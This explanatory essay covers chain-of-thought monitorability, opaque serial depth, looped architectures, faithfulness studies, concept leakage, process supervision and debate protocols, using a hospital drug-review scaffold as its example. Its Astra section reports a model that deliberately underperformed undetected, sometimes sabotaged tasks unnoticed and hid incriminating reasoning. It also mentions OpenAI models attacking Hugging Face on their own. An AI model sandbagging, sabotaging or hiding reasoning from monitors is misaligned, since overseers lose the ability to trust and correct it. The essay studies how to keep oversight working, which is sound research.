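All of these results depend on which points someone marks as readable, and "readable" has no precise technical definition. To decide whether a point is readable, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the information there. They also suggest looking at how developers trained the model, because a model that learned to imitate human writing should use words roughly as people do.

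Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, applied the first approach to DiffusionGemma, a model that doesn't write from left to right. It starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block in up to 48 steps. Between steps it passes on the current tokens and, for each position, a list of numbers that blends the tokens it is considering. The bound on its depth is 608,016 if those intermediate states are unreadable and 23,571 if they are readable. These are 28.6 and 1.1 times the bound of 21,235 for the corresponding ordinary Gemma 4 model. The larger figure is a worst case, since the model usually stops after 12 to 16 steps.

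To find out which figure was more realistic, Engels and colleagues first limited the list for each position to the eight most probable tokens or, in another version, to tokens with a probability above 3 per cent. In both versions, the model did as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics and science, so it did not need the removed information for those tasks.

They then examined the surviving tokens on 800 prompts from real users. Most of those above the probability threshold were guesses at the final text. They either matched a token that ended up in or near that position or had a similar meaning. The eight-token version kept many nonsensical tokens, because once the model was nearly certain of one token, the other seven were more or less arbitrary. In separate tests, monitors could extract about as much from DiffusionGemma's reasoning as from Gemma 4's.

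This is good evidence for the lower figure, but only for this model. DiffusionGemma's design pushes the lists towards the meanings of actual tokens, and Engels and colleagues warn that other designs, or heavy training on final results, could make such states much more opaque. Even someone who can read each version of the block may not know why one version became the next, because every token can change at every step and later words can influence earlier ones.

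Experiments like these require a finished model. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wanted a measure that developers could use when deciding what to train. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, count a point as readable if it meets these conditions:

- The model first learned to produce human-understandable material there, such as text, code or images.
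- Nobody has since added outputs without a meaning from that training, such as new symbols or lists of internal numbers.
- Nobody has modified the model to treat its tokens as a different kind of data, for instance as a code for its internal states.
- Training does not adjust the tokens as if they were continuous numbers inside one long calculation.

An assessor can check all this from the architecture, the training plan and the intended use, before training starts. Sheffield and colleagues find that the measure has grown slowly across openly available models and mostly follows the number of layers. Some proposed designs that reason in internal states would increase it greatly.

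The definition leaves out the effects of ordinary later training, including reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. A chain of thought still counts as readable even if such training has made it impossible to follow. Sheffield and colleagues accept this because they want to separate today's models from much more worrying architectures without deciding how much reinforcement learning is too much. They recommend using the measure alongside direct tests of monitorability.

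The two approaches can give different results. Redwood's rules exclude blends of several tokens, so DiffusionGemma's intermediate lists would probably count as opaque, regardless of what the experiments found. For the hospital, a low figure under Redwood's definition would show that the model has little room for long reasoning outside text, but not that a pharmacist could follow the text or that it accurately reflects what the call did.

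### The dispute over Astra

These distinctions became a subject of public debate in September 2026. Shortly before OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model, The Information reported that the company had used "recurrent depth", or a looped Transformer, in part of it. Kahn (2026) explains in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future…* that such a model feeds the output of a block of layers back into the same block several times before it produces each token. If a model has 60 layers and runs 20 of them four times, each token passes through 120 layers, although the model is no larger. Studies that Kahn cites found that looped models could match ordinary ones with 50 to 90 per cent less computing power.

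Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be "violating one of the few redlines" in the industry. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, pointed out that written reasoning matters because investigators had relied on it in July to work out what had happened when several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face on their own. Other critics worried less about Astra than about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied to OpenAI that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not.

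Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote Redwood's definition, was more worried about Astra itself. In a post quoted in TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), he wrote that Astra appeared able to solve hard competition math problems "entirely in its head". According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*, he also said that this might be the worst single development for AI safety so far.

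Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, answered that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". He and several colleagues said that OpenAI had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. He expected monitoring to become harder, but for reasons that did not depend on architectural changes. Gizmodo noted that he did not deny the use of recurrent depth. He also co-wrote the 2025 position paper, which TNW describes as asking developers to measure monitorability and publish the results.

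Pachocki also said, in a statement quoted by Sheffield and colleagues, that the depth of OpenAI's present models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". If so, Astra has nothing like the unbounded depth of a model with unreadable memory, and it still writes a chain of thought that OpenAI monitors. But the statement did not include the details an outsider would need to calculate the depth, and it does not show what the model can achieve within that depth.

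OpenAI's own tests support part of the critics' case. The *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reports that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text, so it suggests that the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need less reasoning. It also reports that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a commentary on the discussion site LessWrong, praises OpenAI's statements but argues that they seem to play down how much harder monitoring has become.

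These tests compare two models that differ in many ways, so they cannot show how much of the change came from looping. In November, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI examined the causes in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). They used two indirect measures: what a model can solve without written reasoning, and how well it can control the reasoning it does write. Some architectural changes improved unwritten reasoning, as the critics feared. So did better prediction of text, which is consistent with Pachocki's claim that the problem doesn't depend on architecture. Reinforcement learning could increase a model's control over its chain of thought, as could training on text written by other models. The researchers call both measures imperfect but conclude that models' chains of thought will become harder to monitor as the models become more intelligent.

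### Stronger calls under the same limits

The finding about text prediction matters most for a scaffold, because it applies even if nobody changes the architecture again. Developers measure prediction by perplexity. If a model gives the correct next tokens in a text of *N* tokens the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) · Σ ln *p*ᵢ )

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and at one in five its perplexity would be 5. Lowering this number is the direct aim of the first and largest stage of training. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes that companies publish perplexity as a shared measure of progress.

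The figures released for OpenAI's models suggest that single passes have recently improved a great deal. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads them as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then a huge improvement by GPT-6.2. During the flat period, most progress came from later training and from models that reason in writing. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the way performance was measured partly explains the shape of the curve. Mowshowitz doubts this, though he notes that OpenAI tested on a small amount of text and that scores from different families of models are hard to compare.

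Another LessWrong post, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, December 2026), collects evidence that lower perplexity reliably increases what models can do without writing out their reasoning, and that architectural changes can add to the effect. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models before release, sees a similar trend. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

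The same limits on a call can therefore restrict less each year as models get stronger. Of two models with the same depth and the same 300-word allowance, one may settle in a single pass what the other must work out over a page. A stronger model can also infer more from the same context. Given only report 7 and a checklist about bias, it might guess that someone is deciding whether to halve a dose, form a view on the decision and let that view affect its use of the word "moderate". The effect of limits on tools and memory depends less on the model's strength. Without tools, call 54 still can't send a message or open another report, and without memory it can pass information on only through the text it returns.

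A committee that upgrades its model therefore needs to test the calls again, even if the scaffold hasn't changed. One test would be to put all twelve reports into a single call, tell the model to answer without written reasoning, and compare the answer with the scaffold's. If the two are equally good, splitting the task no longer forces the model to write down any of its reasoning. The split would still keep the other eleven reports out of call 54, but in call 99 or call 100 the model could reach the whole conclusion from the records it receives without showing how.

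The committee could also choose a weaker model. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that a smaller model reasoning for longer can match a larger one's performance and be easier to monitor, although it uses more computing power. For call 54, the committee would use a smaller model and raise the 300-word limit, so the pharmacist would have more to read and less of the judgement would happen out of her sight.

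## What the text between calls carries and what it leaves out

Call 99 doesn't receive the trial reports, so it can't correct a wrong number of falls in the record for report 7. For the same reason, its answer has to depend on the records, as in the split version of call 54, unless the model uses what it learned in training.

### Three ways of asking the same question

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, tested whether separate contexts make written reasoning more faithful. Reasoning is faithful if the answer really depends on it and it leaves out nothing that influenced the answer. They prompted one model, built on the same base as Anthropic's Claude 1.3, in three ways:

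- With *chain of thought*, the model reasons step by step and then answers, all in one context.
- With *chain-of-thought decomposition*, it writes subquestions and answers them, still in one context.
- With *factored decomposition*, it writes the subquestions first, and a separate call answers each one without seeing the original question. A last call receives the original question with the list of subquestions and answers.

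For example, to find out whether The Shins formed before Paramore, the model generates questions about when each band formed, gets the answers 1996 and 2004, and outputs "yes".

The test used 300 multiple-choice questions from each of four sets. HotpotQA and StrategyQA questions take several steps to answer, OpenBookQA covers elementary science, and TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions.

To measure dependence, the researchers cut the reasoning off after each step and checked whether the model already gave its final answer. They also inserted a mistake into one step, had the model rewrite the steps after it, and counted how often the answer changed. To look for hidden influences, they biased the prompt, either by having the user suggest a wrong answer or by making "A" the correct answer to every worked example. The reasoning samples they read never mentioned either bias, so a drop in accuracy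 meant something outside the reasoning had affected the answer.

| Measure | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to truncation (higher is more faithful) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers that changed after a mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Change in accuracy under bias, average of both tests | −11.3 points | −16.0 points | −3.6 points |
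| Suggested wrong answer | −21.3 points | −29.1 points | −9.2 points |
| Examples always "A" | −1.2 points | −2.8 points | +2.1 points |

Factored decomposition did best on every measure of faithfulness, but its accuracy was 4.2 points lower than that of chain of thought. With worked examples but no reasoning, the model scored 79.7 per cent, so factored decomposition improved on that baseline by only about a third as much as chain of thought did.

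The middle column helps separate the effect of isolation from the effect of asking subquestions. Writing subquestions in a single context tripled the share of answers that changed after a mistake, and isolation added only another 4.9 points. But subquestions alone made the model more likely to follow a wrong suggestion, and isolation cut the loss from wrong suggestions by about two-thirds. A call that receives only "When was Paramore formed?" contains no information about which answer the user prefers.

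The last call receives the original question again, so it can answer without relying on subanswers that don't fit. The researchers estimated roughly that more than two-thirds of the corrupted samples contained a mistake that should have changed the answer. Since only 33.6 per cent of answers changed under factored decomposition, at least about half of those mistakes had no effect.

Isolation can also reduce a bias by accident. In a further test, users described their own views before asking about politics, philosophy or language technology. The model disagreed with them in 14.7 per cent of its answers under factored decomposition and 4.7 per cent with a chain of thought. Radhakrishnan and colleagues suspected that the model had failed to include the users' views in its subquestions, so they did not count the result as clear evidence of greater faithfulness.

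### How newer models use what they write

That model dates from 2023, and most newer studies look at reasoning within one call instead of repeating the comparison. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested 16 models by removing one sentence of reasoning at a time. On grade-school maths problems, removing a sentence changed the answer 8.8 per cent of the time for GPT-5.4, 4.8 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 87.5 per cent for OpenAI's o4-mini. On medical questions, it changed Claude Opus's answer less than 2 per cent of the time.

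Written reasoning can be useful even when it scores low on this test. Kimi-K2.5 solved 2 per cent of the maths problems without written reasoning and 96 per cent with it, although removing a single step changed only 1.4 per cent of its answers. The remaining steps apparently made up for the missing one.

Basu and Chakraborty attribute o4-mini's high score to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. But *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning faithfulness, found that adding reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers consistently lowered faithfulness in both model families it compared. Results on hidden influences are also mixed. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models were much more faithful than other models, but that study used only one kind of hint and one set of questions. Basu and Chakraborty cite another study, in which reasoning models revealed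 their use of a hint in only 1 to 20 per cent of cases.

Some of the variation comes from how much a model needs written steps to solve the problem. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) planted a wrong step in a model's reasoning, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. With Gemma-2-9B, the error led to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time on grade-school maths, 22.3 per cent on knowledge questions and 40.9 per cent on hard reasoning problems. In *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, Xin (2026) used a puzzle in which four letters swap boxes, so the correct state was known after every swap. The smallest Qwen3 model followed a planted error 16 to 18 per cent of the time, and the 14-billion-parameter model did so 97 to 100 per cent of the time. Without written steps, even the largest models did no better than chance once the puzzle had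 four swaps.

These models relied on the text most when they couldn't do without it, and a stronger model may be able to do without it more often. An advantage of isolation is that it removes the source material whether or not the model needs to write. Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues ran the closest newer test in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (2024). They trained small models to answer from their written reasoning alone, with the question removed. Average accuracy over five sets of problems was 66.6 per cent, against 70.2 per cent for a version that could still see the question. The restricted version generally lost more accuracy when the researchers damaged its reasoning. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the gap between the versions was much larger, at 55.5 per cent against 68.7.

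For the hospital, isolation should work best when the records contain facts that the model can't get any other way. In 2023 the last call might have produced the year The Shins formed without any subanswer. Call 99 is less likely to produce the number of patients who fell in report 7 without the record, unless the trial was in the model's training data. The committee could test this by changing the number in the record and running call 99 again. If the conclusion should change and doesn't, the call is either not using the record or using something else.

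### What the record leaves unexplained

Viteri and colleagues note that their method ensures the text is sufficient for the answer, but doesn't ensure it reflects the computation behind that answer. The model could choose an answer while reading the question and write a justification afterwards, so call 54's "moderate" stays unexplained even if call 99 depends on it entirely. Radhakrishnan and colleagues also found cases where the subanswers supported more than one choice and the model picked one without explaining why.

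The record can also omit facts that a later call needs. He, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design*, studied systems in which one model summarises a long document and another answers questions from the summary. This is roughly what happens between call 56, which fills in the record for report 7, and call 99. If *X* is the document, *Z* the summary and *Y* the answer, the arrangement is

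*X* → *Z* → *Y*

The mutual information *I*(*X*; *Z*) is the number of bits by which knowing the summary reduces uncertainty about the document. If the second model gets its information about the document only through the summary, then

*I*(*X*; *Y*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Z*)

If the record leaves out a fact about report 7, the second model can only guess it or recall it from training data about the trial, however capable the model is.

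Of the faulty summaries, 36.3 per cent contained a wrong answer, 33.3 per cent contained no answer, and 30.4 per cent lacked details that the answer required. A pharmacist can find a wrong number by comparing it with its source sentence, but she can find an omission only if she knows what should have been there.

He and colleagues also found that a larger summariser helped more than a larger reader. On synthetic clinical records, enlarging the summariser from about 1 billion to 7 billion parameters raised accuracy by 60 per cent, while enlarging the reader from 70 billion to 405 billion raised it by only 12 per cent. Those models are old now, but the result suggests that the hospital should use its best model for the calls that write the records before paying for a better one in call 99. Shortening the material isn't always harmful. With the larger summarisers, the system scored 4 points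 higher than GPT-4o reading the clinical records directly.

### Concepts that carried something else

A record can also contain more than it appears to, and concept bottleneck models show how. In the design that Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, one network scores concepts that people chose, such as "increased tremors", and a second network predicts the answer from those scores alone. The concepts are meant to show why the model made its prediction, much as the hospital's records are meant to show what information call 99 had.

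Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, built such a model with deliberately useless concepts. It had to decide whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, and its only concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". The images contained no 4s or 5s, so the true answer to both was always no. The second network should therefore have been right half the time, but it was right 69 per cent of the time.

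The first network output a probability instead of "no", and that probability varied with how closely the digit's shape resembled a 4 or a 5. The second network learned to use those differences. Margeloiu and colleagues had earlier found such leakage in networks trained together, and suggested training the first one without reference to the final task. Mahinpei and colleagues trained it that way, and information still leaked.

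In another experiment, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent facts were true, but the model had concepts for only two of them. Those two facts determine the answer when they agree, but half the time they differ and the answer depends on the third. Knowing only the first two therefore allows at most 75 per cent accuracy, but the model exceeded 90 per cent when both its parts were trained together. Its scores for the first two concepts also contained information about the third fact.

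*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures the leak in bits. Let *y* be the answer, *c* the yes/no concepts, *ĉ* the scores, and *H* the uncertainty that remains:

leakage = *H*(*y* | *c*) − *H*(*y* | *ĉ*, *c*)

In the example with three facts, the two known facts leave no uncertainty half the time and one bit the other half, so *H*(*y* | *c*) is 0.5 bits, the most that could leak.

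Rounding every score to yes or no removes some of the extra information. With 100 meaningless concepts, Mahinpei and colleagues could tell odd digits from even ones 92 per cent of the time from scores, and still 78 per cent of the time from yes/no values. A hundred yes/no values together can describe a digit's shape fairly well, even though each one alone gives little information about it.

Leakage also reduces people's ability to intervene, for example by changing a concept by hand to correct the answer, as *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes leakage about other concepts from leakage about the final task. In the hospital's records, the first kind would be a bias rating that also reflected the number of falls, and the second would be a rating that reflected which dose the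 model favoured. Text written by language models can also carry information beyond its plain meaning.

### Free text, fixed fields or yes and no

The committee can limit how much information passes between calls by choosing the output format, because an output with *n* possible values carries at most log₂*n* bits. Here are three formats for call 54.

| Format | What call 54 returns | Most it can carry | What it loses |
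|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Whether the risk of bias is serious | log₂2 = 1 bit | The degree of risk, the counts and the reasons |
| Fixed fields | One of three ratings, drop-outs among 212 and 208 patients, and whether the report gives reasons | log₂(3 × 213 × 209 × 2) ≈ 18 bits | Anything without a field, such as the frailty of those who left |
| Free text | Up to 300 words of prose | About 4,300 bits, if each word could be any of 20,000 | Whatever the model doesn't mention, and any certainty about what else the words convey |

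The figure for prose far overstates what real English can carry, because most sequences of words make no sense. But even a tenth of it would be more than twenty times what the fixed fields can carry. A narrow format leaves less room for unintended information, but it doesn't ensure that the intended information is correct. If call 54 wrongly returns "no", that one bit could mislead call 99 about the whole trial.

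Strict formats can also make a model worse at the task. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) compared free answers with answers in JSON, a standard format with labelled fields, and three other formats. All six open-weight models lost accuracy on average, while three of the four commercial models lost little or none when nothing enforced the format. *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) found larger losses when the problems were hard for the model. On difficult maths problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 89.3 per cent with free reasoning and 88.7 per cent in JSON, but Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7 to 52.5 per cent, largely because it ran out of room to finish. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2 to 91.0 per cent on a harder mathematics competition. Lee and colleagues found no loss for Haiku 4.5 on another set of maths problems, so a result for one format and task may not hold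 for others.

Researchers also disagree about what causes the loss. Lee and colleagues found that most of the loss in open-weight models came from asking the model for the format. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that asking caused little loss, and that software that blocks any token that would break the format caused a larger one, ranging from 1.2 to 25.3 points across three models.

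There is more agreement on a remedy, which is to let the model reason freely before it fills in the fields. In Fan's tests, this recovered about 80 per cent of the loss for Haiku 4.5 and 87 per cent for GPT-4o-mini. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) found that after reasoning in ordinary language, a model did at least as well when it gave the result in JSON as when it gave it in plain text.

The hospital could therefore split call 54 in two. The first call would write its assessment in prose, and the second would fill in the fields from that prose alone. Later calls would receive about 18 bits from report 7's bias assessment, while the pharmacist could read the full argument. To avoid losing the point about frail patients, the committee could add a field for other concerns, but free text in that field would again allow more information to reach later calls. The committee could send that field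 only to the pharmacist and let her decide whether to pass it to call 99.

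## How the individual steps are checked

Sending a field to the pharmacist helps only if she has time to read it. The hospital can split the checking among the pharmacist, further model calls and ordinary code, which each catch different mistakes.

| Checker | What it receives | What it can decide | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pharmacist | The output of a call, and the trial report if she opens it | Whether a figure matches its source and whether a rating is reasonable | She gets tired, accepts what looks right, and may not notice what is missing |
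| A second model, as in call 55 | The figures and their source sentences | The same kinds of question, for every report, in minutes | It may repeat the first model's mistake or accept a persuasive explanation |
| An ordinary program | The output in fixed fields and the text of the report | Whether an exact rule holds, such as "this sentence occurs in the report" | It passes any error that satisfies the rule |

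Suppose call 51 swaps the two groups in report 7 and returns 208 patients on 5 mg and 212 on 10 mg. A program that checks only that the quoted sentence is in the report and that both numbers are in the sentence will pass this answer. Call 55 and the pharmacist would probably both catch the swap. But neither could tell from that sentence whether a later page gave a different number for the patients who actually took the tablets.

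A program is most useful as a checker when it can compare the output with something dependable. *Guarding LLM-aided Software Transformation Tasks via Component Exoskeletons* (Lamprou, Kalhauge and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a check for models that translate software from one programming language to another. The method extracts partial specifications from the original program, mostly automatically, and checks that the new version meets them. It can still miss faults that the specifications don't cover. The hospital can compare figures and quotations with the trial reports in the same way, but no report contains the right answer to call 54.

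A second model can check the rating in call 54. The committee could give it the pages without the first call's answer, so that the answer doesn't sway it, and the scaffold would then compare the two ratings. However, the second model may make the same mistake as the first, and the comparison would not catch it. A vote among repeated calls has the same limitation.

### Five hours for a hundred outputs

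At three minutes each, the pharmacist needs five hours to read a hundred outputs. Three minutes is an average, since call 51 takes seconds and call 99 requires her to compare an answer with twelve records. If she reads *n* of the *N* outputs at random and *k* of them are wrong, the chance that she reads at least one wrong output is

1 − C(*N* − *k*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. For a single bad output, this is just *n*/*N*.

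| Outputs read | Time | Chance of reading a single bad one | Chance of reading at least one of five bad ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 minutes | 10% | 42% |
| 25 | 1 hour 15 minutes | 25% | 77% |
| 50 | 2 hours 30 minutes | 50% | 97% |
| 100 | 5 hours | 100% | 100% |

Random checks therefore catch common faults but usually miss rare ones. If the model misreads group sizes in many reports, she may notice within half an hour. But a half-hour check will miss a single swapped pair of dose groups nine times out of ten. These figures also assume that she recognises every error she reads. If she recognises four in five, her chance of finding a single bad output among ten falls to 8 per cent.

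The pharmacist can do better by leaving some of the work to code. Code can compare the 36 outputs that extract figures with their source sentences, and confirm that the twelve one-page records copy the earlier answers correctly. She can then spend 48 minutes reading the twelve bias ratings and the four calls that combine the results, which most affect the answer and which code can't check. In the other twelve minutes of an hour, she can read four of the 36 extraction outputs, chosen at random. But if one of the 36 were wrong, she would have only a one-in-nine chance of reading it, and the code would still have missed the swapped groups.

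Even reading every output one at a time may not reveal a question that nobody asked, such as whether the drop-outs in report 7 explain the falls.

### Training a model to judge steps

People can get more steps checked in the same time by labelling many steps once and training a model on the labels. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI did this for difficult mathematics problems in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). In one problem, the denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times the numerator, and the fraction equals 2/5. A model's solution uses *x* for the numerator, gives the equation *x*/(3*x* − 7) = 2/5, and continues line by line to 5*x* = 6*x* − 14. People marked each line as correct, incorrect or ambiguous. The training set contained 800,000 such labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

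The researchers trained one checker on these labels, which is process supervision, and another on whether each solution reached the right final answer, which is outcome supervision. The first checker estimated the probability *p* that each step was correct and multiplied the probabilities to score a solution with *m* steps:

score = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₘ

To compare the checkers, the researchers had each one choose the best of many solutions to the same problem. The step-trained checker chose a correct solution for 78.2 per cent of 500 test problems. The outcome-trained checker did only slightly better than picking the most common answer. On 234 newer exam questions in mathematics and science, the step-trained checker scored 72.9 per cent, the outcome-trained one 63.8 and the most common answer 61.3.

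The two checkers had learned from different solutions, which may explain part of the gap. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which the large step-trained checker replaced the human labellers and every new checker learned from identical solutions. The checkers trained on steps still did better than those trained on outcomes. Outcome training improved when the labels came from the large checker's judgement of whole solutions rather than from an answer key, because grading by answer key also passes solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning.

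An earlier study by Uesato and colleagues found that the two methods gave similar results on grade-school maths. Lightman and colleagues used a more capable model, far more human feedback and harder problems, so the advantage of training on steps may depend on those conditions.

OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), the company's summary of the work, presents the result as a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performed better. It adds that process supervision directly trains a model to reason in ways that people endorse. But Lightman and colleagues used these methods to train only the checkers, not the model that wrote the solutions, so the experiment couldn't show whether such training would make that model's reasoning more honest. OpenAI also said it was unknown how far the results would extend beyond mathematics.

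Later researchers found limits even within mathematics. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) points out that the steps so far can all be correct without leading to the answer, so a checker that is good at judging finished solutions can miss where an unfinished one is heading. Step labels are also hard to get, so *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) aims to produce them without people. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses both step labels and final answers for training, and its step labels still come from the set that OpenAI released in 2023.

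Training on final answers alone may also make written reasoning less faithful, as the RFEval results suggested.

### Approving steps by how they look

A mathematician can usually tell whether one line follows from another, but someone reviewing a proposal or a judgement can often say only how good it looks. Suppose the pharmacist rates each step before anyone acts on it, and the hospital tunes its model on her approval. Training then never rewards the model for the consequences of its steps, which gives it less incentive to learn to tamper with records or people to get a better result. Some alignment researchers accept this benefit but argue that the method forces a choice between two problems.

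If the pharmacist approves only steps she understands, a good step earns no credit when she can't see the reason for it, and the system can't go far beyond her own understanding. Suppose that, after processing all twelve reports, a model proposes asking one trial's investigators about their patients' kidney function. This might be the best question to ask, or one of many plausible questions that lead nowhere. To tell which, she would need to know most of what the model has learned about the trials, so checking the step would mean nearly redoing the review.

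The alternative is to approve the kinds of proposal that have worked well before. But this again rewards results, which gives the model an incentive to learn whatever produces them. The model can also learn to treat approval as the goal, and if the pharmacist can't check its explanations, they may gradually become more persuasive than accurate.

Supporters of process supervision reply that a model that makes its steps look better than they are is much less dangerous than one that tries to take control of the process. Critics largely agree. The two sides disagree more about how much is lost by using the method. Critics concede that little or nothing may be lost with models that are bad at working things out for themselves, but they expect the loss to become very large as models improve. Reviewers could reduce the loss, but not eliminate it, by using other models to help them understand a proposal.

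The objection is weaker against Ought's version, which keeps each step small, than against versions that let a model reason for hours before proposing anything. Small steps give a model less opportunity to mislead the reviewer, but also to discover anything she couldn't have found herself.

### When nobody can find the bad step

A model can also save the pharmacist time by finding the step that most needs her attention. In an AI debate, one model defends an answer, another attacks it, and a person judges only the point they end up disputing. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that has made a large change to a program. A second model claims that one function returns a wrong value, and the dispute narrows until it depends on which version of a software library is installed, which a person can look up. If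 every claim splits into eight and the debate goes three levels down, the person judges one claim instead of 512.

This works only if the critic can find the bad step. A dishonest debater might say that a number with several hundred digits is prime when it is the product of two large primes. The debater divides the range from 2 to the number's square root into 100 intervals and claims that each interval contains no factor. A fast test can show that the number isn't prime without revealing its factors, so both debaters know that one of the 100 claims is false. Neither can tell which, because nobody knows a fast way to find the factors. A judge who examines one interval will probably pick a true claim, and dividing that interval further doesn't help.

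Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. The judge can't reject every argument that the critic says contains an error but can't locate, because a critic can say the same about a long argument that is sound. The problem also arises without deliberately chosen numbers. In 2020 experiments, people debating physics questions could build arguments for false answers in which even a knowledgeable opponent struggled to find the mistake.

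Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose prover-estimator debate, in which the critic no longer has to find the error. A prover splits its claim into subclaims, and the critic, called the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks one subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right. The process repeats on that subclaim until a person judges the last one. If the prover has identified the direction of the estimator's error, it earns a reward proportional to that error.

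In the example with primes, the estimator can assign each of the 100 intervals a 1 in 100 chance of being the only one that contains a factor. Together, these probabilities imply that the number isn't prime. If the prover hasn't located the factor, it will probably pick an interval without one, where the estimator is wrong by only 1/100. After another split into 100, the error is at most 1/100². The prover therefore gains almost nothing by making the flaw hard to find.

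The guarantee for honest provers requires two assumptions. The prover must be able to answer every subclaim correctly, and its argument must be stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. In a stable argument, if each subclaim has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, then

P(the conclusion changes) ≤ *ρ* × *ε*

however the errors coincide. The smaller *ρ* is, the more stable the argument. In call 99, seven of the nine trials that counted serious falls had fewer on 5 mg. At least three of those seven would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. If a random three are wrong, each of the seven has a 3/7 chance of being wrong and the majority is certain to disappear, so *ρ* is 7/3. An argument that fails if any one of its 100 steps fails has a *ρ* of 100.

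With *d* levels of splitting, the theorem guarantees an honest prover an average reward of at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1), whatever the estimator does. At two levels, this minimum is about 0.08 when *ρ* is 7/3 and 0.000001 when *ρ* is 100. The protocol may therefore reject a correct argument if it is too unstable. This makes the protocol less useful but not less safe, because an honest estimator can still win on average against a dishonest prover whose argument is unstable.

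Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the estimator's effort as comparable to the prover's. But their bound on that effort includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims in each split. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and about 17 million for the eight calls that the hospital makes for each report, so the result is practical only for splits into few subclaims. The theorem also assumes that the person's final judgement is correct, and it doesn't show that training will find the strategies it describes. One alignment researcher admired the formal work but thought it shouldn't greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem.

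Three of the paper's authors found and fixed an error in the main theorem of an earlier draft, and the July 2026 version includes the correction. Computers can now do much of this checking for mathematics.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that every step of a proof follows from the rules of logic. The kernel applies the same rules whether a person or an opaque model wrote the proof, so nobody has to understand the model to know that the proof is valid.

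In late October 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This concerned a puzzle called 3-SAT, which can be described as a row of *n* switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and at least one of the three must be in its named position. The puzzle is to find out whether any of the 2^*n* possible settings satisfies every rule. According to the hypothesis, there is some constant *c* > 0 for which every algorithm needs 2^(*cn*) steps on the hardest cases. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, gives the main part of the new algorithm's running time as

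2^(O(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*))

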